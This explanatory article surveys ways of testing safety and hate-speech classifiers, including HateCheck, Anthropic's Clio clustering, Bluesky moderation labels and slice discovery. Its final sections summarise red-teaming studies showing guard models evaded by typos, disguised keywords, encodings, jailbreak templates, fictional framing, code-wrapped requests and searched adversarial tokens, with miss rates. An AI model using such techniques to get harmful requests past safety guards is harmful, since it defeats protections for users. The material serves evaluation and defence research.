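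SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it hardly flagged anything. A classifier that never flagged a text would score 100% on the non-hateful cases and 31.2% on the whole suite, where SiftNinja scored 33.2%. It flagged 3.8% of the negated sentences but only 2.1% of the threats phrased as general statements, so it can't have been telling the two apart. Slurs were the exception. SiftNinja flagged half of the hateful ones and 81.5% of the reclaimed ones. Among the reclaimed slurs, it flagged every case with four of the five words and none with the fifth, as a word list would.

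The templates are the same for every group, so the suite also revealed failures tied to particular groups. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection classified only 34.9% of the templated cases about women correctly, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups. The other model did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the tweets they were trained on. HateCheck can't confirm this because it only records the models' decisions.

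These scores are out of date because Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective API. Retraining can change the results substantially. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic in the same collection.

### Counter speech, from an interview to an error rate

In the interviews, the most common concern about moderation was counter speech, meaning direct replies to hate that oppose it. One interviewee said that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and that the system would then pick up the reply. Earlier studies had also noticed this problem, but a sample of errors can't show how often a classifier flags counter speech.

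Röttger and colleagues therefore wrote 173 cases that denounce hate by quoting it and 141 that do so by referring to it without a full quotation. A typical case repeats an insult and calls it hurtful. Perspective API wrongly flagged 84.4% of the first group and 81.6% of the second. Anyone can run the same cases on another classifier to measure how often it makes the error the interviewee described.

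Later studies measured this failure again and found that it persisted through several generations of models. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 classified less than half of the counter speech correctly in almost all of the eleven languages they tried. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open language models on counter speech that quoted hate. Averaged over different definitions of hate speech in the prompt, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

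Current models do much better. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful cases. The paper gives no separate figure for counter speech, but a score that high allows fewer than 80 errors in the suite. Even if every error fell on the 314 counter speech cases, GPT-6 Sol would have classified about three quarters of them correctly, compared with 17% for Perspective API in 2020.

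Classifiers still mistake some real posts that only quote or mention hate for hate speech, at least when they are trained on labelled examples. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found such posts among the tweets that the best of these classifiers scored highest.

### What the suite leaves out

HateCheck has no test cases for humour. Interviewees and earlier studies had raised it, but whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values, so the researchers saw no way to label such cases clearly. Leaving humour out helps explain the high agreement between annotators, but it also means the suite can't test sarcasm, one of van Aken and colleagues' categories of missed comments.

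Every case is also a single text, so the suite can't reveal failures that depend on the earlier messages in a conversation, on who is speaking or on an accompanying image. Röttger and colleagues knowingly left out some other things. One interviewee, a black woman, described abuse that targeted her race and gender together, but each template names only one group. The suite doesn't cover slurs that have appeared since 2020 either.

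The hardest omissions to notice are failures that neither the interviewees nor the literature mentioned, so it matters who the researchers talk to. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) consulted local experts in Southeast Asia and added groups that HateCheck lacks, such as people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. The models they tested had the most trouble with slang. The models also struggled with implicit hate and counter speech, so HateCheck's original list of failures was still useful in Southeast Asia.

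*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier extension, kept more of the original design. Native speakers adapted the cases to ten more languages, for a total of 36,582 cases. The researchers chose groups to suit each language but based the tests on the original interviews, which they describe as anglocentric. The labels are also less certain than the English ones because annotators disagreed more often. The researchers kept every case because their language experts attributed most of the disagreements to annotators who had not followed the guidelines.

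A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts had a macro-F1 of 84.7% on new posts from its Spanish dataset, but only 69.5% on the suite's Spanish test cases. It misclassified most negated hateful statements in every language, with accuracy from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. On counter speech that quoted hate, accuracy ranged from 10.3% in Arabic to 61.4% in Polish.

### An audit of commercial moderation services

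*Lost in Moderation* covers five commercial services: Perspective API and those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Hartmann and colleagues sent them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They took their texts from four existing datasets, not from HateCheck, and balanced them so that half were hateful. They sorted the errors using a list of failures known from earlier research, including the HateCheck study.

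Whether a service flagged too much or too little depended on the dataset. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection of implicit hate and harmless statements, Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, it missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 42.3%. Google's service was the most indiscriminate. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

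The researchers also tested directly whether group names changed the services' scores, by replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on average in every service, while words for Latino people often lowered it slightly. This is stronger evidence than a difference in error rates between groups, which could arise because the texts about one group are harder to classify.

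They then sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives by hand, guided by SHAP, a method that hides words in a text to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 6% to 27% of the false positives, depending on the service, and counter speech for 6% to 9%. Implicit hate was the largest category of false negatives for every service, at 19% to 28%. Spelling variations made up at most 3% of false negatives, and negation at most 4%.

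Hartmann and colleagues conclude that spelling and negation now cause the services fewer problems. Their evidence is the share of errors from each cause, which could also be low because the datasets contained few misspelled or negated sentences. HateCheck has enough of both to determine which explanation is right. Hate that refers to a group by an unfamiliar name made up 8% to 15% of the false negatives, but HateCheck's templates use plain names and common slurs, so even a perfect score would not rule out this failure.

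The audit reports a kappa of 0.61 between its two coders for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, excluding texts that either coder marked as unsure. In the final results, the "unsure" category covers 9% to 18% of the errors, depending on the service and the type of error. It includes errors the coders could not explain, so it could contain a failure mode missing from their list.

### What a passed test proves

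Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of a particular weakness. Perspective API, for example, caught 85.0% of HateCheck's implicitly hateful cases in 2020 but missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts in the 2024 audit. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the service and different scores from it. Still, HateCheck's implicit cases all name the group, often next to an obviously hostile comparison, while much of the hate in ToxiGen is less direct.

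HateCheck scores also don't reliably show which current model is best on real posts. Paschalides and colleagues tested the same models on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. GPT-6 Sol had the best HateCheck score, 0.976, but its macro-F1 on the comments was only 0.682. CoPE, a model built to apply moderation policies, fell from 0.936 on HateCheck to 0.676 on the comments, while Decider, a small open model, rose from 0.730 to 0.801. Some of the gap may reflect disputed labels or a different idea of hate speech among the annotators. Newer models may also have seen HateCheck's cases in training, since it has been public since 2021.

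A high overall score can also hide a failure that the individual test cases reveal. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck and compared their decisions on sentences that differed only in the group they named. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful cases) above 95%. Yet two of them missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. One of the BERT models in the original study had a much larger gap of the same kind.

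The models also gave a reason for each decision. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed the version about women but caught others, it described that version as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, yet cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template. Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision. They also tried adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, but the gap remained.

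Some of the remaining errors may not be failures. All four models were wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Many of these cases were abuse aimed at an individual, such as "You make me sick". HateCheck labels such sentences non-hateful because they don't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group, while the models' predictions reflect a broader definition of hate speech. A platform that bans all personal abuse would want its classifier to flag these sentences, even though HateCheck counts that as an error.

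## Clio's clustering of live conversations to check safety classifiers

HateCheck can measure only the failures that somebody thought to write test cases for. Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its language model Claude, starts from what users type. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic grouped live conversations by subject and then looked for groups in which its safety classifiers flagged too much or too little.

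### From conversations to clusters

A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. The answer is at most two sentences and should leave out names and other personal details. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Clio groups these lists with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres, k, among the lists and assigns each list to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its lists and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster. The number of clusters can reach many thousands, but Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because they could help abusers work out how much similar traffic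 they can send before it forms its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that the name describes what distinguishes the cluster. To protect privacy, Clio then drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any whose descriptions still contain private information. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

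For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. If a safety analysis overlooks a small group, the privacy rules are therefore not the cause.

The clusters are fairly accurate. Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% of ordinary conversations and 84% of harmful ones in the right broad category. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which may also have lowered the quality of the invented conversations.

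### Flag rates and concern scores

To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic took a random sample of 500,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai over two weeks in late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favourite books should get a 1, and an explicit threat of violence a 5. For each of Clio's clusters, Anthropic compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

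Concern scores and flag rates had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. The researchers then inspected the clusters where the two measures diverged. A high concern score with a low flag rate suggests false negatives, and the reverse suggests false positives.

The correlation compares cluster averages, so it could be high even if the classifiers and the scoring model disagreed about many individual conversations. The two measures are also on different scales, so someone has to decide what flag rate to expect from a cluster with an average concern score of 3 before calling its actual rate too low.

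### The errors in the divergent clusters

Three kinds of harmless conversation stood out among the classifiers' false positives: requests for help with resumes and job applications, programming questions (many related to security or networking), and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A chart in the paper shows a fourth group, about choosing profile pictures and headshots.

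The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy forbids. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". GLiGuard also missed some harmful roleplay prompts.

The classifiers flagged 31% of the roleplay conversations, but some of the other 69% were probably harmless, and the paper doesn't report how many broke the rules. It also gives no flag rates for the translations or for the three main groups of false positives, so the size of these failures is unknown.

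Tamkin and colleagues suggest a cause for only one of the errors. They say the classifiers may have flagged resumes because resumes contain a lot of personal information, which is also common in attempts to target or track people. They don't report testing this idea, though a simple test would be to remove the phone numbers and addresses from some flagged resumes and run the classifiers again. They don't explain the Dungeons & Dragons errors, but an obvious guess is that words such as "attacks" and "damage" triggered the classifiers.

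Even without known causes, these findings are useful because a benchmark would probably have missed them. Few people would think to write test cases about a fictional paladin's armour. A benchmark organised by type of harm would also group an explicit story with a translation of one, hiding the difference between them. Clio separated them because its summaries describe what the user asked Claude to do.

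The choice of summary also limits what Clio can find. If a classifier fails on very long conversations, which are spread evenly across subjects, no cluster of similar requests will stand out. Analysts can colour the clusters by other attributes, such as language or number of turns, but they first have to suspect that the attribute matters.

Clustering also revealed abuse that a classifier could not have detected by judging conversations one at a time. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service. Anthropic removed them.

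### A model's score as the gold label

Nobody read and labelled the 500,000 conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues explicitly treated the concern score as the ground truth. This avoids the work of labelling by hand, but it can reveal only errors on which the classifiers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagree. If both miss a threat phrased in slang, the conversation gets a low concern score and no flag, so the classifiers appear to work well on its cluster. The same happens if both wrongly rate a harmless subject as dangerous.

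The summarising model and the safety classifier are likely to share blind spots, because language models learn from similar text and tend to struggle with the same things. *Clio* notes that the summarising model can miss sarcasm and misread slang, which have also caused safety classifiers to fail.

The researchers compared the concern scores with human judgement on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84, which measures how similarly the two sets of scores ordered the conversations from least to most harmful. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and Anthropic's automated safety tools had already flagged the other half. Harmful conversations that the tools had missed could appear only in the random half, and there were probably very few of them among those 100 conversations. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the scoring model recognises false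 negatives.

Some divergences may also reflect different rules rather than errors. The concern score rates how harmful a conversation is "from a safety perspective", and its instructions don't mention Anthropic's usage policy. Conversations involving possible self-harm get a 4, for instance, although someone who confides thoughts of self-harm to Claude may not be breaking any rule. As with the disputed gold labels in benchmarks, a person has to read the conversations to tell whether the classifier was wrong.

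### Five misses in a cluster of 1,000

Averaging over a cluster hides rare failures. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 conversations about cooking, and the classifier flags 10 of them but misses five others that contain serious threats. The flag rate is 1.0%, and it would have been only 1.5% if the classifier had caught all five.

The cluster's average concern score barely changes either. If the scoring model gives each of the five threats a 5 and every other conversation a 1, the average rises from 1.00 to 1.02. The same five threats would raise it more in a smaller cluster.

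| Conversations in the cluster | Largest change in flag rate from five misses | Largest rise in average concern score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 points | 1.00 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 points | 0.002 |

An analyst would surely notice the five threats in a cluster of 20 but not in a cluster of 1,000. If 3% of the conversations in the larger cluster don't belong there, that is 30 conversations, six times the number of threats. The paper's chart of divergent clusters omits those with an average concern score below 1.75 for readability. The cooking cluster would need 188 conversations with a score of 5 to appear on it.

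Using more clusters makes each one smaller, but analysts then have more to inspect and the flag rates are less reliable. With 20 conversations per cluster, the flag rates would diverge by chance in many clusters.

The paper acknowledges that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as an isolated case of extreme misuse. Some patterns may not reach the clustering stage. If a type of request occurs once in every million conversations, a random sample of 500,000 has only a 39% chance of containing an example.

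An analyst could reduce the dilution by clustering only the conversations that have a concern score of 4 or 5 but that the classifier did not flag. The researchers did something similar for false positives when they clustered flagged conversations and looked for groups with low concern scores. With this selection, the five threats would be mixed only with other apparent misses, though there could still be many of these. If the scoring model wrongly gave a high score to one harmless conversation in a thousand, the sample would contain about 500 false alarms.

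### Clusters of labelled posts on Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely repeat an analysis like Anthropic's, because companies don't publish their users' conversations or their classifiers' decisions. The social network Bluesky is an exception, because its posts are public and so are the labels its moderation service applies to them, such as "rude", "threat" and "self-harm". *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) collected 10.7 million post labels from 2025 and clustered the posts under each label.

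Their method resembled Clio's, but the embedding model processed images and video as well as text, and they clustered the posts with a different algorithm, HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of similar posts and treats the rest as noise. For the nine labels that name a type of harm, it discarded between 18.5% and 53.0% of the posts. A language model then described and named the clusters.

Rare patterns are even harder to see with these settings than with k-means. The researchers chose the minimum cluster size automatically for each label, favouring dense, well-separated groups. The minimum was 139 posts for self-harm and 4,815 for pornography. A type of error with fewer examples could not form its own cluster, so it was either treated as noise or absorbed into a larger group.

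One cluster did expose a classification error. It contained posts sharing an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. Bluesky had labelled them as self-harm. Singh and colleagues suggest that the automated system classified the image by its appearance, without accounting for context. That is plausible, since software applies most of the self-harm labels, but they did not test this explanation on these posts.

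Bluesky's human moderators, not a classifier, apply the labels for rude posts, threats and intolerance, so a wrongly labelled post in one of those clusters shows how people interpreted the rules.

The clustering could not find false negatives because it included only posts that already had a label. The researchers looked for them in two other ways. First, they read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 10 unsafe posts in categories it mostly labels automatically, but none of the 17 in categories that depend on human moderators.

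The second method used known harmful posts to search for similar ones. The researchers took 336 posts with automated labels and a single image. For each one, they searched 40 million posts for the most similar unlabelled image post. They ran these matches through their reconstruction of Bluesky's automated system, which combines a commercial image classifier called Hive with published rules for turning its scores into labels. The reconstruction flagged 47. Two annotators read the other 289 and agreed that 36 were unsafe.

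The researchers had the scores and the rules, so they could see why the reconstruction let each of the 36 posts through. In 22 cases, Hive gave a relevant score that fell below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave a high score to a category that the rules don't use, such as "general suggestive". This is much better evidence about causes than the guess about resumes in the Clio study. The reconstruction assumes that Bluesky still uses the published rules, but it flagged 92.6% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. The study doesn't show that changing the rules would help. The "general suggestive" category also covers shirtless men and swimwear, so a rule based on it would probably flag many beach photographs.

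Similarity search can find rarer failures than clustering because it can start from a single known example. But it finds only misses that resemble something the system has already caught, so it would not find a new kind of harm.

### Slice discovery

Clio and the Bluesky study group texts without regard to whether the classifier was right, whereas slice discovery algorithms use the classifier's errors to form the groups. A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic, and the algorithms search for slices that have unusually high error rates and that a person can understand. They need a gold label for every example, which live traffic doesn't have.

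Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present an influential algorithm of this kind. Domino first embeds each example with a model trained on paired data, such as images and their captions, so that the embeddings of images and phrases can be compared. It then fits a statistical model that assigns each example to a slice. The weight of slice j for an example is proportional to:

P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(gold label | j)^γ × P(model's prediction | j)^γ

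P(j) is the share of all examples that fall in the slice, and the other terms measure how typical the example's embedding, label and prediction are for that slice. γ controls how much the errors matter. When it is 0, Domino groups examples only by content, as Clio does. When it is large, examples with the same label and the same prediction tend to fall in the same slice, so a slice may consist almost entirely of false positives. Finally, Domino compares each slice with thousands of phrases and uses the closest one as its description.

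To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with one or more known slices where a model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, its top description was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

The study used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, so it did not test safety classifiers. Its "rare" slices made up 1% to 10% of their class in the training data, so five threats among 1,000 conversations (0.5%) would be rarer than any of them.

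The paper also tested slices caused by shortcuts. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs may learn to look for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them, and so miss patients who don't have one yet. For slices like this in photographs, Domino's statistical model did worse than a simple baseline that sorted the examples by label and prediction, with all the false positives in one group and all the false negatives in another. Researchers who sort a safety classifier's errors by hand usually begin with the same division.

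Two later studies applied slice discovery to toxic comments. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, and found a slice of toxic comments that mostly expressed a positive attitude towards minority groups. After reading the comments, the researchers concluded that the classifier tended to treat this attitude as a sign of harmlessness. This is the reverse of the trigger word problem, where a classifier treats names of minorities as a sign of toxicity. The researchers did not check their explanation by rewriting any comments.

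Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, added a human annotator to the process. Their algorithm picks out errors that may belong to the same group, or slice, and the annotator says whether they do. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available information about which errors belonged to the slice. But people had defined these slices beforehand, so the result shows that the method can save labour on known failure modes, and doesn't show whether it can discover unknown ones.

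### Whether people interpret the groups correctly

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups, using a model that detects objects in photographs. Like the *Domino* experiments, their study did not involve safety classifiers.

The researchers recruited 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, and every image in a group contained the same type of object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some came from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know which were which. For each group, they described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

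The researchers then checked these hypotheses on a new sample of matching images. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
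| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's improvement over the random errors was statistically significant. Even so, more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong, as were about half of those from PlaneSpot. A developer who acted on a wrong hypothesis would have collected new training data for a problem that didn't exist. The study also provides little evidence about rare failures, because it excluded the 44 hypotheses with the fewest matching images.

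Groups that looked consistent were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms search for errors, so they may select the few pizza images on which the model failed and leave out the many on which it succeeded. The three students who saw each group all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups.

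Reviewers judged 99% of Clio's names for random conversations to be accurate, and annotators gave the cluster names in the Bluesky study an average of 4.58 out of 5. These ratings show that the names describe the clusters' contents well, but not that a classifier fails on everything that fits a name.

Clio avoids part of the problem because it forms its clusters without using the classifiers' decisions, so a cluster about resumes should include the resumes that the classifiers handled correctly. But analysts then pick the most divergent of thousands of clusters, and some of these will diverge by chance. Measuring the flag rate again on new conversations about the same subject would show which differences are real. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* describes a tool for this kind of check, designed to collect every example in a dataset that fits a given description.

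### Grouping by how a model fails

Wang and colleagues grouped errors by the training examples that had influenced them, so that the errors in a group would share a cause and not just a subject. Their algorithm still uses k-means, but it clusters errors by the estimated effect of each training example on the prediction, not by the meaning of the text.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't require the training data. The system, ProbeLLM, generates questions, checks a language model's answers and collects the wrong ones. GPT-5.2 then compares each wrong answer with the correct one and writes a description of the error. ProbeLLM embeds the question and this description together, so two physics questions may end up in different clusters if the tested model misread one and made an arithmetic mistake in the other.

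ProbeLLM uses HDBSCAN to form the clusters and a language model to describe them. It gives the language model a few typical failures from the centre of a cluster, along with failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help the language model describe where a weakness ends. Without them, it might describe the tested model as bad at chemistry when that model only gets one type of chemistry question wrong.

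The researchers tested ProbeLLM on 12 language models, starting from benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding and programming. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11 clusters averaging about 14 failures each, while failures on the original benchmarks formed two clusters averaging 114. Smaller clusters can reveal more specific weaknesses, but for the five models with published figures, the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, discarded between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise.

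Huang and colleagues did not test ProbeLLM on safety classifiers, and it would need some changes to work on them. They used only questions with answers that software could verify, while people often disagree about whether a text is harmful. A wrong answer to a question also contains clues about what went wrong, but a bare "safe" or "unsafe" label does not, so a language model asked to describe a classifier's error would have to guess at the reason from the text.

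The paired examples would be easier to adapt. An analyst could match each resume that Anthropic's classifiers flagged with the most similar one they did not flag. If the flagged resumes usually contained a home address and the others did not, that would support the explanation in *Clio*. The analyst could then test that explanation directly by adding or removing the address.

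## Altered and machine-generated inputs as tests of guard models

HateCheck and Clio rely on texts that people wrote, as testers or as users. Automated search can generate and test thousands of texts that no user has sent yet, but the quality of its results depends on how well it separates real errors from false ones.

### Generator, check and score

A search has three parts. The generator takes a text x with the correct label y and produces a set of variants, V(x). The check decides whether a variant x′ still deserves the label y. The score measures how close the classifier f came to an error, or just whether it made one. The search succeeds if it finds an x′ for which all of this holds:

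x′ is in V(x), the correct label of x′ is still y, and f(x′) ≠ y

This is a special case of the definition in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which counts an attack as successful if the change causes the model to err and satisfies a set of constraints. These can cover meaning, grammar, the amount of change and whether a reader would notice the tampering. For a safety classifier, the essential constraint is that the correct label stays the same, as it does when a change only makes a threat ungrammatical.

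A search for guard model failures will produce false ones if it doesn't reliably check that altered prompts are still harmful. Suppose software rewrites 1,000 harmful prompts and accidentally makes 100 of them harmless. A guard model that catches 95% of the 900 that are still harmful misses 45. If it also correctly passes 98 of the 100 harmless ones, a search without a check would count 143 failures, of which only 45 are real. With a guard that catches 99% and passes the same 98 harmless prompts, only 9 of 107 reported failures would be real.

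Morris and colleagues found many false discoveries when they examined two well-known programs that replace words in film reviews with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. In one review, a program changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched its label from positive to negative, as most readers would. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree", and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened one program's checks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

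They also found that one program had a higher published success rate than the other because its checks were laxer. When both used the same checks, the other program's search method worked better. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same checks.

Generators also differ in whether they adapt to the classifier's outputs. A fixed alteration applies the same rule to every text, as HateCheck's spelling tests do, so the resulting error rates are easy to compare between models. An adaptive search uses the classifier's outputs to decide what to try next. Its success rate is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it depends on how many attempts the search is allowed.

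### Hateful statements without slurs

An early adaptive search was aimed at hate speech that contains no slurs. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, gave the language model GPT-3 examples of hateful or harmless statements about 13 minority groups and had it write more. This produced 274,186 statements, 98.2% of them free of swear words and slurs. For 14,174 of them, the researchers also used HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, to steer the writing. The program ranked each possible next word by the sum of two terms:

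0.5 × log P(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log P(wrong verdict, according to HateBERT)

The first term keeps the text fluent, and the second steers it towards statements that the classifier mislabels. After hateful examples, the program favoured words that raised the probability HateBERT assigned to the statement being harmless. After harmless examples, it favoured words that lowered that probability, so the search targeted both false negatives and false positives.

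To test the method, the researchers generated two statements from each of 125 prompts, one with the search and one without it. HateBERT misclassified 33 of the statements generated with the search and 21 of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Human raters judged 67.7% of the statements from hateful prompts to be toxic without the search, but only 40.3% with it. The search had often lowered the toxicity score by producing a less toxic statement. Of the statements from harmless prompts, raters judged 95.2% to be harmless without the search and 92.1% with it.

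ToxiGen labels most statements according to the prompt that produced them. Anyone who treats these labels as ground truth will count some of a classifier's correct decisions as misses, especially on statements produced by search.

Some of the weaknesses were real, because training HateBERT on ToxiGen raised its AUROC on three collections of hate speech written by people from 0.60, 0.60 and 0.47 to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.66. But the search may have contributed little. Training only on statements produced by the search gave 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54, while training on the same number of statements generated without it gave 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59.

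### Fifteen guard models and altered prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral, a general language model instructed to act as a guard. They used 100 plainly dangerous prompts and, as a control, 100 harmless ones. Software made most of the alterations, such as putting one random typo in each keyword. The researchers wrote the indirect versions of the prompts by hand because they found that automatic rewriting often changed the meaning.

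The table averages their results over the 15 models. The third column gives the miss rate for a typical variant. In the last column, a prompt counts as missed if at least one variant got past the guard.

| Change to the harmful prompt | Variants | Missed, typical variant | Missed, best variant per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% | |
| Typos in keywords | 5 | 17% | 31% |
| Disguised keywords | 6 | 18% | 42% |
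| Encoded text | 3 | 70% | 92% |
| Indirect wording | 1 | 30% | |
| Public jailbreak templates | 84 | 13% | 61% |
| Fictional scenes | 5 | 27% | 39% |
| Requests wrapped in program code | 8 | 61% | 92% |
| One added token, found by search | | | 45% |
| Four added tokens, found by search | | | 96% |

Only the last two rows involve an adaptive search, which used each guard's internal calculations to choose the tokens and so required access to the guard's weights.

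The two percentage columns can differ greatly. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded of these models, missed 10% of harmful prompts in a typical jailbreak template, but each of the 100 prompts got past it in at least one of the 84 templates. The 10% applies to someone who picks a template at random, and the 100% to someone who can try them all and see which one gets through.

Testing more variants of a prompt doesn't always reveal many more failures. Each of the five kinds of typo made the same model miss between 6% and 13% of the prompts. If the misses had been independent, about 39% of the prompts would have got past the model with at least one kind of typo. Only 20% did, so the typos tended to work on the same prompts.

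The control set changes the ranking of the models. IBM's Granite Guardian series seemed almost unaffected by typos and disguised keywords, but it no longer seemed as robust when the researchers altered harmless prompts in the same way.

| | Four Granite Guardian models | Eleven other models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with typos, missed | 1% | 23% |
| Harmless prompts with typos, flagged | 22% | 0.5% |
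| Harmful prompts with disguised keywords, missed | 1% | 24% |
| Harmless prompts with disguised keywords, flagged | 42% | 6% |

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite Guardian models have learned to treat disguised keywords as a sign of danger, whatever the prompt asks for. Researchers studying other classifiers call this kind of cue a shortcut. With one of the encodings, a small Granite Guardian model flagged every prompt and a larger one flagged none. Neither model could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the small model would have scored perfectly on a test with only harmful prompts.

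The fictional scenes provide some evidence that guards memorise known attacks. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of the prompts in a published version of this attack. When the researchers reworded its template but kept its logic, the models missed between 29% and 98%. The new wording may also be more effective, since it raised the miss rate of 14 of the 15 models, including some that had already missed many of the original prompts. Memorisation would explain why the rise was so steep for models that had missed almost none of them.

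These rates have wide margins of error. With 100 prompts, a measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%. The prompts were also blatantly harmful, so Bassani and Sanchez warn that a good result does not prove robustness.

### Public prompts and new prompts

If guards memorise published attacks, they should do worse on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts often put a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. They were a fixed set, written without automated search.

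Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite-Guardian looks best by that standard.

However, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything will do much better on the public set even if it has memorised none of the prompts. Young's overall figures allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set.

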